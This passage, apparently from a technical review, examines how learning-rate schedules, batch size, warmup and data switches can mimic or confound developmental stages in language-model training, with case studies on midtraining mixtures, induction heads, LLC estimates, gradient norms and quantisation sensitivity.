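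The same problem can arise when the result is good. Zhu and colleagues also tried cutting the batch size from 4k to 1k at the start of the phase and then letting it grow to 8k. Compared with growth from 4k to 8k, the cut lowered the average score from 33.79 to 33.24 on old data but raised it from 47.71 to 49.07 on new data. The two changes together gained 15.28 points. The new data account for 13.92 of those points if they are counted before the batch-size cut, but for 15.83 points, or 104% of the gain, if they are counted after it.

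Averaging over the two orders gives a percentage, but it depends on that choice of convention and doesn't predict what happens when someone changes only the data. A report should instead give the four measurements, which do predict this.

Some interactions come from the scale of the measurement. A test score close to its maximum has little room to rise, so a second improvement looks smaller than the first even if the two work independently. Using the log-odds of a correct answer instead might remove that interaction. But if a change helps at one learning rate and hurts at the other, as moving the data to the end did, no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can remove the interaction.

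### How much learning rate the new data get

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that late data get very little learning rate. With $\gamma(t)$ the share of new data in the batch at step $t$, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* measures their total exposure as

$$R=\int_0^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt .$$

At a constant learning rate, the model's exposure to new data depends only on how much there is. Under a linear decay to a fiftieth of the peak, new data spread evenly over the decay are trained on at an average of 51% of the peak learning rate. If the same data come only in the last quarter, the average is 14%, so exposure falls by a factor of about 3.6. For the last tenth, the average is 7%.

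A simplified model in the same study adds the effect of noise. In this model the new data train some features that the old data never touch. For one such feature with curvature $\lambda$, initial error $\theta_0$ and gradient noise of variance $\nu$, the expected final loss is

$$\tfrac12\lambda\theta_0^2e^{-2\lambda R(0)}+\frac h2\,\lambda\nu\int_0^T\eta(s)^2e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds,$$

where $R(s)$ is the exposure to new data after time $s$ and $h$ is the time between updates. The first term is what the model hasn't yet learned. The second is noise, and only later updates from new data can remove it.

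At a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ is the same for every timing, so the first term doesn't change. Late data work best in this case because putting all the new data at the end makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every earlier moment, which leaves the least noise. With decay, the first term depends on the timing too. For example, a feature with $\lambda R(0)=2$ at a constant learning rate keeps 2% of its initial loss. Under the full decay, with a quarter of the data new, it keeps 13% if the new data are spread evenly and 57% if they all come at the end.

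The researchers proved that using the new data only late in training stops being the best choice in this model when a linear decay removes more than about 37% of the learning rate and the share of new data is small enough. If the learning rate decays to a fiftieth of its original value, that share must be below about 62%, as were all the shares they tested. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on a simple loss, so the exact limits probably don't carry over to real models, but the explanation fits the experiments. For the dense model under full decay, the gap between the best and worst timings was 0.068 nats with 10% new data and 0.007 nats with 47.75%.

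In the quality-aware law, new data are a cleaner version of the old, while in this model they contain something the old data lack. In both, it is better to use the new data late when the learning rate and batch size are constant. Real midtraining mixtures probably include both kinds of data.

Trainers can check a finished run for the same problem with a training re-evaluation curve. They run the final model on the batches it trained on and plot the loss on each batch against the step at which the model trained on it. If all the batches come from one source, a low stretch marks the text that the final model fits best. When that stretch comes well before the end, the learning rate was probably too low during the last batches for them to change the model much. Some text is easier to predict, so the curve can't compare old data with new directly, and each source needs its own curve.

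### Starting the decay after the new data

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also compares the usual schedule, in which the decay starts when the new data are introduced, with a constant learning rate and with a later, shorter decay. In the table, the last stretch of training uses only the new data, and the numbers are changes in loss on FineMath text relative to a constant learning rate.

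| Model and share of new data | Steps with new data | Decay starts with the new data | Later decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10% | 1,000 | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Dense, 25% | 2,500 | −0.024 | −0.044 |
| Dense, 47.75% | 4,775 | −0.039 | −0.053 |
| Mixture of experts, 25% of 4 billion tokens | 238 | +0.031 | −0.010 |
| Mixture of experts, 25% of 10 billion tokens | 596 | +0.012 | −0.026 |
| Mixture of experts, 47.75% of 10 billion tokens | 1,138 | +0.010 | −0.029 |

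The later decay covered the last 40% of these steps for the dense model and the last 20% for the other model. It gave the lowest loss of the options tested in every row. The same was true in all 19 comparisons of this kind in the study, including two that replaced the mathematics with Python code. The best decay length varied with the model and with how gradually the new data arrived.

The third column shows that a decay starting with the new data can help or hurt. Within each model, the decay does better as the stretch of new data gets longer. A trial with short branches could therefore get the sign of the effect wrong for a full-length phase. The study has no branches with only old data, so it can't show whether the same decay would have helped more or less without the new data.

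Delaying the decay also makes the record easier to interpret. In the first row, the new data arrive at step 9,000 and the decay starts at step 9,600, so a bend at step 9,000 can't come from the decay. A bend at step 9,600 could come from either, since the model is still learning from the new data, but a branch that keeps the learning rate constant from that step would separate the two effects.

Both the amount of new data in the mixture and its timing matter. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) found that the two interact strongly. Trainers who change both between runs therefore can't credit an improvement to either one alone.

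Zhu and colleagues recommend a different schedule, which cuts the batch size when the better data arrive, keeps it low for a while, then raises it again and finally lowers the learning rate. In their main comparison, with 108 billion tokens of midtraining, this schedule averaged 51.46 points, against 49.76 for WSD and 48.48 for cosine. The extra steps that a smaller batch gives for the same number of tokens can't fully explain this gain, because in an earlier comparison a constant batch of 2k took the most steps of all and averaged only 46.94.

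Their tests on public data show that the schedule alone can change scores considerably. Within each model, every run started from the same checkpoint and read the same 30 billion tokens in the same order. With the new schedule, the 15-billion-parameter model scored 49.5 on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, against 36.0 with the best of the other schedules. The GSM8K score of a 600-million-parameter model rose from 7.8 to 16.3. A team that changed its data and schedule together could easily credit differences of this size to the data. Each model had only one run per schedule, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the new schedule did best on every reported test for both models.

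This schedule reduces the batch size at the step where the new data arrive. The smaller batch raises the noise, so the loss may fall less than it would have from the data alone, or even rise. Later, as the batch grows, the noise falls and the scores improve. In the main comparison, the model stayed close to the WSD run during the low-batch period and overtook it while the batch was growing. That improvement looks like a new stage, although the data hadn't changed since the start of the phase.

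Data switches can also change a model's internals. In the mixture-of-experts runs of the joint-schedule study, the load-balancing loss, which penalizes sending most tokens to a few experts, spiked sharply after an abrupt switch. Introducing the new data gradually at the same constant learning rate largely avoided the spike, so the abrupt switch must have caused it. The abrupt switch also changed which experts were busiest more than a gradual introduction did, but those two runs had different learning-rate schedules, so the data may not explain all of the difference. Someone tracking the experts could mistake this reshuffling for a developmental transition.

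### A control branch with none of the new data

Trainers who can't run all four branches can still answer part of the question with a good control. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) machine-translated ClimbMix, an English pretraining collection, into German and tested the resulting corpus. They started from a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, taken after its first stage of pretraining, and trained five branches for about 12 billion tokens each, all with a fresh optimiser and the same schedule. The German text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the mixture, and ClimbMix supplied the rest.

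The average score on four German tests rose with each step, from 45.4% with no German text to 47.9%, 48.5%, 48.9% and 49.9%. The average on the English versions barely changed, from 66.3% in the first branch to 66.6% in the last.

The branch with 0% German text is the control. It had the same restart, schedule, number of tokens and switch to ClimbMix as the other branches, so the 4.5-point difference between the 20% and 0% branches excludes their effects. Comparing the 20% branch with the original checkpoint would have mixed those effects with the effect of the German text.

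Testing several shares of German text also helps, because each share had only one run. If the German text had no effect, the probability of the five branches falling in this order by chance would be 1 in 120. More than half of the gain came with the first 5%, or about 600 million tokens, so a small addition to a late mixture can change a benchmark score.

The control doesn't remove every difference. Kraus and colleagues chose the German documents with the highest estimated translation quality, so the German text may also have been better than average in other ways. Every branch followed the same learning-rate schedule, so the result is the effect of the data under that schedule ($D_D$ in the notation above), which might be larger or smaller at a constant learning rate.

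The same paper reports a weaker comparison using a 600-million-parameter model. Kraus and colleagues first trained the model on one German web corpus, then continued on either a second web corpus or KletterMix. The KletterMix branch scored 1.8 points higher than the other branch and 1.1 points higher than the starting checkpoint. The 1.8-point difference compares the two corpora under the same conditions, but the 1.1-point gain also includes the effect of further training, so it can't show how much the new text contributed. The standard errors of these averages are about 1.3 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

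The choice of which branch to add depends on the claim. If a team claims that new data taught the model a skill, the most useful control is a branch with the old data and the same decay. If it claims that the skill needed a low learning rate, the control is a branch with the new data at a constant rate. Only a claim about how the new data and the decay interact requires all four branches.

Short branches take little compute. Four branches of 12 billion tokens each would add 0.2% to the 25 trillion tokens that Soofi S had been trained on by the end of its decay. But the measured effects may depend on the length of the branch. In the mixture-of-experts results above, extending the continuation from 4 to 10 billion tokens cut the harm from an early decay by more than half. Running the branches at two lengths would show whether the effects are still changing.

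### A rise with neither cause

The *Index SLM Technical Report* also describes a jump in scores long before the decay. For the first trillion tokens, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored about 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36. The learning rate was constant and the data mixture hadn't changed, so neither a planned data switch nor decay can explain the rise. The team can't explain it but suggests that good data and a high, stable learning rate may have been enough to cause it.

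This makes the jump a better candidate for an intrinsic transition than anything in the decay phase, but doesn't prove it is one. Both tests offer four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the earlier scores were close to that. The model may have learned the material gradually and only then become able to pick the matching answer. An accident in the data order, like the one Marin found in its 32-billion-parameter run, could also have caused the jump without changing the planned mixture. Repeating this stretch of training from the checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens, once with the data reshuffled and once with a lower learning rate, would test whether the jump depends on either.

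## Changing the schedule to test a candidate transition

The strongest test of a candidate transition is to repeat a stretch of training with one thing changed, as suggested for the jump in the Index scores. For an imposed event, this means moving it to a different point in the run or leaving it out. Repeating part of a large run takes a lot of compute, but several teams have trained small models under different schedules and looked for induction heads, the best-documented candidate. Their results suggest that induction heads can form without any change in the learning rate. They also show that stopping a run too early can easily make such a change seem necessary.

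### Moving an event and removing it

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 until step 10,000, when the trainers halve it, and an ability appears at step 12,000. In a second run with the same initial weights and data order, they halve the learning rate at step 14,000 instead. The new date of the ability depends on what controls it:

| What sets the date | Step at which the ability appears in the second run |
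|---|---|
| A fixed delay after the halving | 16,000 |
| A fixed number of steps or tokens | 12,000 |
| A fixed cumulative learning rate | 11,000 |

The last row follows from the cumulative learning rate in the first run, which was $10{,}000\times0.001+2{,}000\times0.0005=11$ when the ability appeared. Without the halving, training reaches a cumulative rate of 11 after 11,000 steps. The ability then moves in the opposite direction to the event, and someone who simply compares dates could easily misinterpret this.

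If the ability appears at step 11,000 or 12,000, it precedes the delayed halving, so the halving can't have caused it. Delaying an event is therefore more useful than bringing it forward. The test can start from the checkpoint at step 10,000 and needs only a little over 2,000 more steps to rule the event out. Warmup is an exception because changing it means restarting from the first step. The delay must be several times the gap between checkpoints, or the trainers won't be able to tell whether the ability moved earlier or later.

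Removing the event altogether is harder to interpret. If the ability doesn't appear, it may depend on the event, or it may just appear later than the end of the run. The run should therefore continue well past the point at which the ability appeared in the original, and a report of a negative result should give the training length in steps, tokens and cumulative learning rate.

### The original evidence for induction heads

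Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, each trained once. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a passage with the loss at the 500th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the size of the model.

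Induction heads formed in the same window. The team identified them by repeating a random sequence of tokens and measuring how much each head attended to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. The loss curve also had a visible bump, the only place where its descent did not steadily slow. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The team considered the schedule as a cause but found no scheduled change in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay that seemed to match the window. This is reasonable for the large models but less clear-cut for the small ones (one to six layers), where warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. The stated date of the transition, "approximately 13 billion tokens", must be a misprint, because the small models trained on only about 10 billion. Aoyama and colleagues cite the range as 1 to 3 billion,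 so a dash is probably missing. If so, warmup ended inside the window, as the original team acknowledge, and could have affected when the transition happened.

The small models' training runs also include a clear example of an imposed change. The team reduced weight decay at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, and every loss curve deviates slightly at that step.

In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step rose at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly just before or during the transition. The four smaller models in the series went through the transition without this increase, so the increase wasn't necessary for it. The timing in this series is approximate because the team saved these models only when the step count had doubled. For models whose batch size didn't change, that leaves a single snapshot inside the window, at 4.3 billion tokens.

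A change of architecture gives better evidence that the schedule did not set the date. An induction head has to know which token came before the one it attends to, and normally a head in an earlier layer supplies this. Olsson and colleagues built "smeared key" models in which every head can get the information directly. Attention compares a query with a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$, and they replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

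$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ keeps the share between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and it came earlier than usual in two-layer models. The training was otherwise identical, including the warmup. Since the timing changed while the schedule stayed the same, the schedule alone can't determine when the transition happens. But the transition might still require both a suitable architecture and a suitable learning rate, and testing that requires changing the schedule.

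*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar test on the data. Induction heads kept developing even with 95% of the training samples masked in the window where they emerge. The samples that most influenced the heads were spread evenly over training, and influential samples from other periods worked just as well inside the window. A particular batch is therefore unlikely to set off the transition.

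*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a two-layer model trained on an artificial task to 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them make up an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. The head formed slightly faster without the other 16, so in this simple case, at least, the abruptness of the transition comes from the three quantities that make up the head.

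### A language model with a constant learning rate

Hoogland and colleagues trained their small language model at a constant learning rate of 0.001, without warmup or decay, and kept the batch size and text source fixed. The model had two attention layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and they trained it on about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps.

They located stages with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss behaves close to the current weights. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $\ell$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

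$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is 1 in simple cases. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^4+w_2^4$, the area is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The second landscape is more degenerate, meaning that the weights can move further before the loss rises noticeably. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one with an ordinary quadratic effect adds ½, however steep the curve.

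Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions. The team instead sampled weights around each checkpoint with small, noisy gradient steps and compared the average loss of the samples with that of the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb E\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

The sampled weights follow a distribution proportional to $\exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$. Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favors weights near the checkpoint $w^*$. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler finds many weights with low loss, so the LLC estimate is small. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took around 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for training the model.

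They then smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever it was flat against the logarithm of training time. The boundaries depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the threshold for calling the curve flat. Measuring training time on a different scale does not move a peak or trough to a different point in training, but it may move a point where the curve only flattens.

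| Stage | Steps | Cumulative learning rate at the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | 0.9 | Learns which token tends to follow each token |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | 6.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 8.5 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 17 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
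| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 50 | No significant change found |

The attention and behaviour measures in the last column come from separate tests, so the LLC isn't the only evidence for these stages. (The next section compares such markers.) The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to work together in stage 2, before any visible change in what they attended to.

The team imposed no changes on this model's training after the first step, so a change in the learning rate, batch size or data mixture cannot explain the induction heads that begin to form 8,500 steps later. An accident in the order of the data is also unlikely to explain them, because the team repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the batches, and found the first four stages every time. In three of the five runs, the last stage split into further stages, so boundaries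 late in training are less reliable.

This is nearly an ideal removal test because it rules out a change in learning rate as the trigger. But it covers only one learning rate, so the heads might not form at a rate ten times higher or lower.

### A regression model with a changing learning rate

The same paper also divides the training of a much smaller transformer into five stages, and here the schedule did change. The model had about 52,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. It saw up to eight examples of inputs and outputs from a random linear function and had to predict the output for a new input. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 over the first 250,000 steps and fell linearly over the next 250,000. (The paper labels these stages LR1 to LR5, with LR standing for linear regression rather than learning rate. They are called regression stages 1 to 5 here.)

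The boundaries were at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps. In regression stage 1 the model learned the best prediction it could make without using the examples, and in stage 2 it learned to use them. In stages 3 and 4 it became worse at unusually large inputs, many weights in its normalisation layers shrank towards zero, and the estimated LLC fell.

The boundary nearest the learning-rate peak comes 70,000 steps after it, and the LLC decreases both before and after the peak. This is only mild evidence against an effect of the schedule, because a gradual rise in the learning rate could affect training long before or after the peak.

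The estimator gives a reason for concern. For a single direction with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, working through the formula gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ were zero, the curvature $h$ would cancel and the estimate would be the correct ½. With $\gamma$ above zero, flatter directions count for less. With the settings in the paper's text for the language model ($n\beta\approx22$ and $\gamma=100$), a direction with curvature 4.6 counts for half its true value. The estimate therefore depends partly on curvature, which tends to fall as the learning rate rises.

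Noise also lowers the LLC estimate. At a higher learning rate, the weights lie further from the minimum, so the sampler can reach losses lower than the starting checkpoint's, which reduces the difference in the formula. The learning rate was rising throughout regression stage 3 and for most of stage 4, so both effects could have made the LLC appear to fall even if the model had stopped changing.

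Other measurements from the same run suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Curvature began to rise again at around step 120,000, while the learning rate was still rising and the LLC was still falling, so lower curvature can't explain the later part of the fall. The LLC was also lower at step 320,000 than at step 180,000, when the learning rate was still rising, even though the learning rate was about the same at both steps. An effect that depended only on the current learning rate would have given similar LLC values. The shrinking of the normalisation weights is also a real change inside the model, and it happened without weight decay.

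But a long period at a high learning rate may have shrunk those weights, which would make the change schedule-dependent. The nearly identical stages across the five seeds don't rule this out. All five runs presumably followed the same schedule, so their stages would match whether the schedule or the model set the boundaries.

A run at a constant learning rate would help. At 0.0015, a run of 500,000 steps has the same total cumulative learning rate as the original. If the original rate started and ended near zero, and if the stages depend on cumulative progress, the last three boundaries should move as follows:

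| Original boundary | Learning rate at that step | Cumulative learning rate | Predicted step at a constant 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.0005 | 10 | 6,400 |
| 126,000 | 0.0015 | 95 | 64,000 |
| 320,000 | 0.0022 | 556 | 370,000 |

The first two should come much earlier and the last one later, and these shifts would be hard to confuse with random variation. If the LLC no longer falls but the model and its weights develop as before, the schedule caused the fall by affecting the measurement. If the normalisation weights no longer shrink either, the change depends on something in the original schedule. It would be reasonable to call the falling LLC intrinsic only if the LLC still falls and the normalisation weights still shrink.

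A little evidence of this kind already exists for regression stage 1. In a side experiment, the team trained similar models with a peak learning rate of 0.01 and different sets of tasks. All of them also started by learning to make the best prediction possible without using the examples.

### Do induction heads need warmup?

A January 2026 blog post by Qu and Liu, *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, seems to contradict the constant-rate result. They trained a two-layer transformer on web text at three constant learning rates and found no induction heads. When they added 100 steps of warmup, the heads appeared at one of the three rates. They set the length of each run in the main comparison so that its cumulative learning rate reached about 3, and later extended the run at the highest rate.

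| Learning rate after any warmup | Steps | Cumulative learning rate | Without warmup | With 100 steps of warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 50,000 | 3 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.0006 | 5,000 | 3 | No induction heads | Induction heads |
| 0.006 | 500 | 3 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.006 | 5,000 | 30 | Not reported | No induction heads |

To detect the heads, they repeated a random sequence of 10 tokens five times and took the highest score of any head. Guessing would give a score of about 0.1.

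In the middle row, warmup reduces the cumulative learning rate by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.0006=0.03$, or 1% of the total. The run with warmup had slightly less training by this measure but still developed the heads. If the result holds up, what happens in the first 100 steps can affect the model thousands of steps later. A plausible reason is that warmup avoids the instability described in the section on warmup.

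The result leaves open whether the heads would form at a constant learning rate with longer training. At a cumulative learning rate of 3, the language model of Hoogland and colleagues was at step 3,000, in the middle of stage 2, and its induction heads formed 5,500 steps later. With the same cutoff, that model would also have counted as a failure. Qu and Liu would have had to train at 0.0006 for 14,000 to 28,000 steps, instead of 5,000, to reach the cumulative learning rates at which its heads formed.

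The two models differ too much for this to be a prediction. Qu and Liu's model had vectors three times as wide, feed-forward layers and probably a larger vocabulary. With warmup, it developed induction heads within the 5,000 steps. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, a model with a context of 1,024 tokens should have them before step 5,000 if its batches hold at least four sequences. So the missing warmup probably delayed the heads, but we can't tell from the comparison whether they would have formed at step 6,000, step 30,000 or not at all.

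The longer run at 0.006 reached a cumulative learning rate of 30, well beyond the 17 at which stage 4 ended in the constant-rate model, so a learning rate this high may prevent the heads from forming. At 0.00006, warmup didn't help even though the model trained for ten times as many steps as the successful one. Equal cumulative learning rates don't guarantee equal progress here, and this model may have needed more training.

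Qu and Liu don't give the batch size or report repeats with other seeds, so in a borderline case, one success and one failure could be due to chance. They also varied the length of warmup and found that the heads appeared soonest with 100 steps. Adding a cosine decay after warmup made little difference: the heads still formed at a learning rate of 0.0006 but not at 0.006.

Warmup does not always work either. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) altered the attention design and found that lowering the learning rate prevented the heads from failing, while warmup to the same constant rate only delayed the failure.

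Two additions to the experiment would test whether the constant run at 0.0006 never forms induction heads or only forms them late. The first would extend that run to 30,000 steps, for a cumulative learning rate of 18, with at least three seeds. The second would branch from its checkpoint at step 5,000, lower the learning rate and warm it up again. If induction heads appeared soon afterwards, the abrupt start would not have done permanent damage.

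### Batch size, context length and the date of the transition

Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula for the transition date appears in the first section, made the most precise measurements of timing. They varied the context length and the batch size, which ranged from 4 to 512 sequences. To date the transition, they fitted three straight segments to each curve of head scores and took the end of the first segment. They repeated six configurations with three seeds each, and the dates for each configuration matched closely.

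They trained all their own models with the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, and a cosine schedule, so the formula has no learning-rate term.

The schedule also varied slightly with the batch size. Every run lasted a billion tokens, with warmup over the first 1% of steps, so larger batches meant fewer steps and a faster decay. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a run with batches of 4 had 244,000 steps, and the formula puts the transition at step 4,700, soon after warmup. A run with batches of 512 had only 1,900 steps, and the formula puts the transition at step 780, when the learning rate had already fallen to about two-thirds of its peak.

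Timing the transition by cumulative learning rate instead of steps corrects for the changing schedule. Assuming that the cosine ends at zero, the transition comes at a cumulative learning rate of about 1.7 with the small batches and 0.34 with the large ones. The ratio is 5.1, compared with 6.0 in steps, so the exponent for batch size would fall from 0.37 to about 0.34. The changing schedule therefore explains only a small part of the effect of batch size.

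Across these studies, induction heads form at very different cumulative learning rates:

| Model | Schedule | Cumulative learning rate when induction heads form |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues, batches of 512 | Short warmup, then cosine | 0.34 (from the formula) |
| Aoyama and colleagues, batches of 4 | Short warmup, then cosine | 1.7 (from the formula) |
| Qu and Liu, 0.0006 with warmup | 100 steps of warmup, then constant | Below 3 |
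| Qu and Liu, 0.0006 without warmup | Constant | Above 3, if at all |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Constant | 8.5 to 17 |

The formula doesn't fit the last model. With batches of 100 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that induction heads form at about step 1,400, but they formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The model was much smaller than any used to fit the formula and had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens instead of about 50,000. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect when induction heads form, and the lack of warmup may have added to the delay. This mismatch is a reason not to use the formula to decide whether a transition in an unusual model is late.

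For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, allowing for warmup improves the prediction. They trained on about a million tokens per step, or 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula gives step 360. Their warmup lasted about 1,430 steps, so at step 360 the learning rate was only a quarter of its peak. If the transition needs as much cumulative learning rate as 360 steps at the peak would provide, it should come at step

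$$\sqrt{2\times1{,}430\times360}\approx1{,}000,$$

or after 1.1 billion tokens. This is at the lower end of the 1 to 3 billion that they probably meant to report. The match could be a coincidence, since their context is four times as long as any in the fit and their peak learning rate may have been different. It does suggest that a long warmup delays induction heads by a predictable amount.

Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the head scores rise faster once the transition had begun, but had no significant effect on when it began. With too little repetition, the heads didn't form at all. In another experiment, they used artificial text to control how often a token recurred within a passage and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the heads formed if the same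 token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less.

### What is intrinsic and what is only timing

Induction heads pass the removal test for changes in the learning rate. They form under a cosine schedule, at a constant rate after warmup and, in at least one model, at a constant rate from the first step. Their formation doesn't depend on a particular batch of text or a cut in weight decay. The evidence that the transition is intrinsic is therefore strong for ordinary text and moderate learning rates.

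The order of the stages may be intrinsic as well. Ordinary induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so part of the order follows from how the circuit works. The evidence for the rest of the order comes mainly from one small model, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that every transformer develops in the same way.

The training step at which induction heads form varies severalfold with batch size and context length, and probably varies with warmup too. A team that sees them form in fewer steps after doubling its batch size, or in more steps after lengthening warmup, has not found a new kind of development.

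Very high learning rates may be an exception. If longer runs and more seeds confirm that the heads never form at 0.006, then whether they form does depend on the schedule over that wider range of rates, just as it depends on having enough context and repetition. This matters less for someone assessing a large run, because a learning rate that prevents such a basic skill would probably also produce a poor loss.

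Changing when induction heads form could still affect the final model. Aoyama and colleagues found that, with a context of 1,024 tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. It was higher with smaller batches, where the heads formed later, and with larger batches, where they formed earlier. But batch size affects the loss in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the timing itself mattered. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models whose heads form earlier end up with similar abilities to those whose heads form later. A fairer comparison would train two models with the same batch size and data, delay the heads in one with a slightly longer warmup, and test both long after their heads have formed.

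## Stage markers other than the loss

Researchers also track the size of a model's gradients and weights, the curvature of the loss, the model's internal activations and the words it predicts, and they have reported stages in nearly all of these markers. Bends in the curves of two markers are better evidence of a transition than a bend in one, but only if the learning rate didn't cause both. This table sorts the markers by how directly a change in the learning rate affects them, starting with the most directly affected.

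| Marker | What it measures | Effect of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm and weight norm | Length of the gradient and of the weights | Direct, through the balance with weight decay |
| Sharpness | Largest curvature of the loss | Direct, through the stability limit |
| Sensitivity to quantisation | Loss added by rounding the weights | Rises sharply during decay |
| Hidden states fitted to weight statistics | Groups of checkpoints with similar weights | Inherited from the weight statistics |
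| LLC | Degeneracy of the loss landscape | Partial, through curvature and noise |
| Spectrum of representations | How many directions the activations use | Not tested, but one phase coincides with warmup |
| Per-token predictions | Which words the model expects | Mostly through the speed of learning |
| Induction scores | Attention to what followed an earlier occurrence | Mostly through the speed of learning |

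### Gradient and weight norms

The gradient norm often rises near the end of a long run. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule and saw the norm more than double. The rise comes from the way the learning rate, weight decay and normalisation layers interact, though it could be mistaken for a new stage.

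A normalisation layer rescales its input to a fixed size, so enlarging the weights just before it doesn't change the output. The gradient therefore has no component along those weights. With plain gradient descent and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, their squared norm follows

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

Weight decay shrinks the weights and the gradient steps lengthen them. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, the two effects balance at

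$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}} .$$

Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth makes this target ratio ten times as large. The actual ratio rises less, because the weights approach the balance more slowly at a low learning rate. They need on the order of 10,000 steps with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.05$, and on the order of a million at a hundredth of that learning rate. A rougher version of the argument holds for AdamW, the common variant of Adam with this kind of weight decay.

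Defazio then reduced the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the target ratio constant. Most of the late rise disappeared, and the weight norm, which had been falling quickly, became much steadier. The final loss was also lower. The rise in the gradient norm was therefore mostly an effect of the schedule and the weight decay. Runs of 10 billion tokens are too short to show this rise, so a small trial may not reveal that a large run will have it.

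Gradient and weight norms can drift even when the learning rate is constant. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) studied a method that never lowers the learning rate and uses a running average of the weights as the finished model. With a weight decay of 0.05, the gradient norm more than doubled during training. With a weight decay of 0.002, the gradient norm was flatter, but the weight norm grew.

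The averaging explains part of this, because the average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. Averaging checkpoints to remove noise lowers the norm in the same way. If four checkpoints have equal norms and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, their average has a norm about 4% smaller. Researchers looking for a boundary in the weight norm should therefore compare averages only with other averages.

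### Sensitivity to quantisation

Quantisation stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory, but the rounding raises the loss. Two 2024 studies, by Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al., concluded that this increase grows as a model trains on more data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, traced most of that growth to learning-rate decay.

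One study measured the relative rise in loss from quantisation, $L(\hat w)/L(w)-1$, where $\hat w$ are the quantised weights, across checkpoints from six public model families. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its sensitivity to 4-bit quantisation rose early in training, then stayed roughly level until the learning rate decayed, when it climbed further than at any earlier point.

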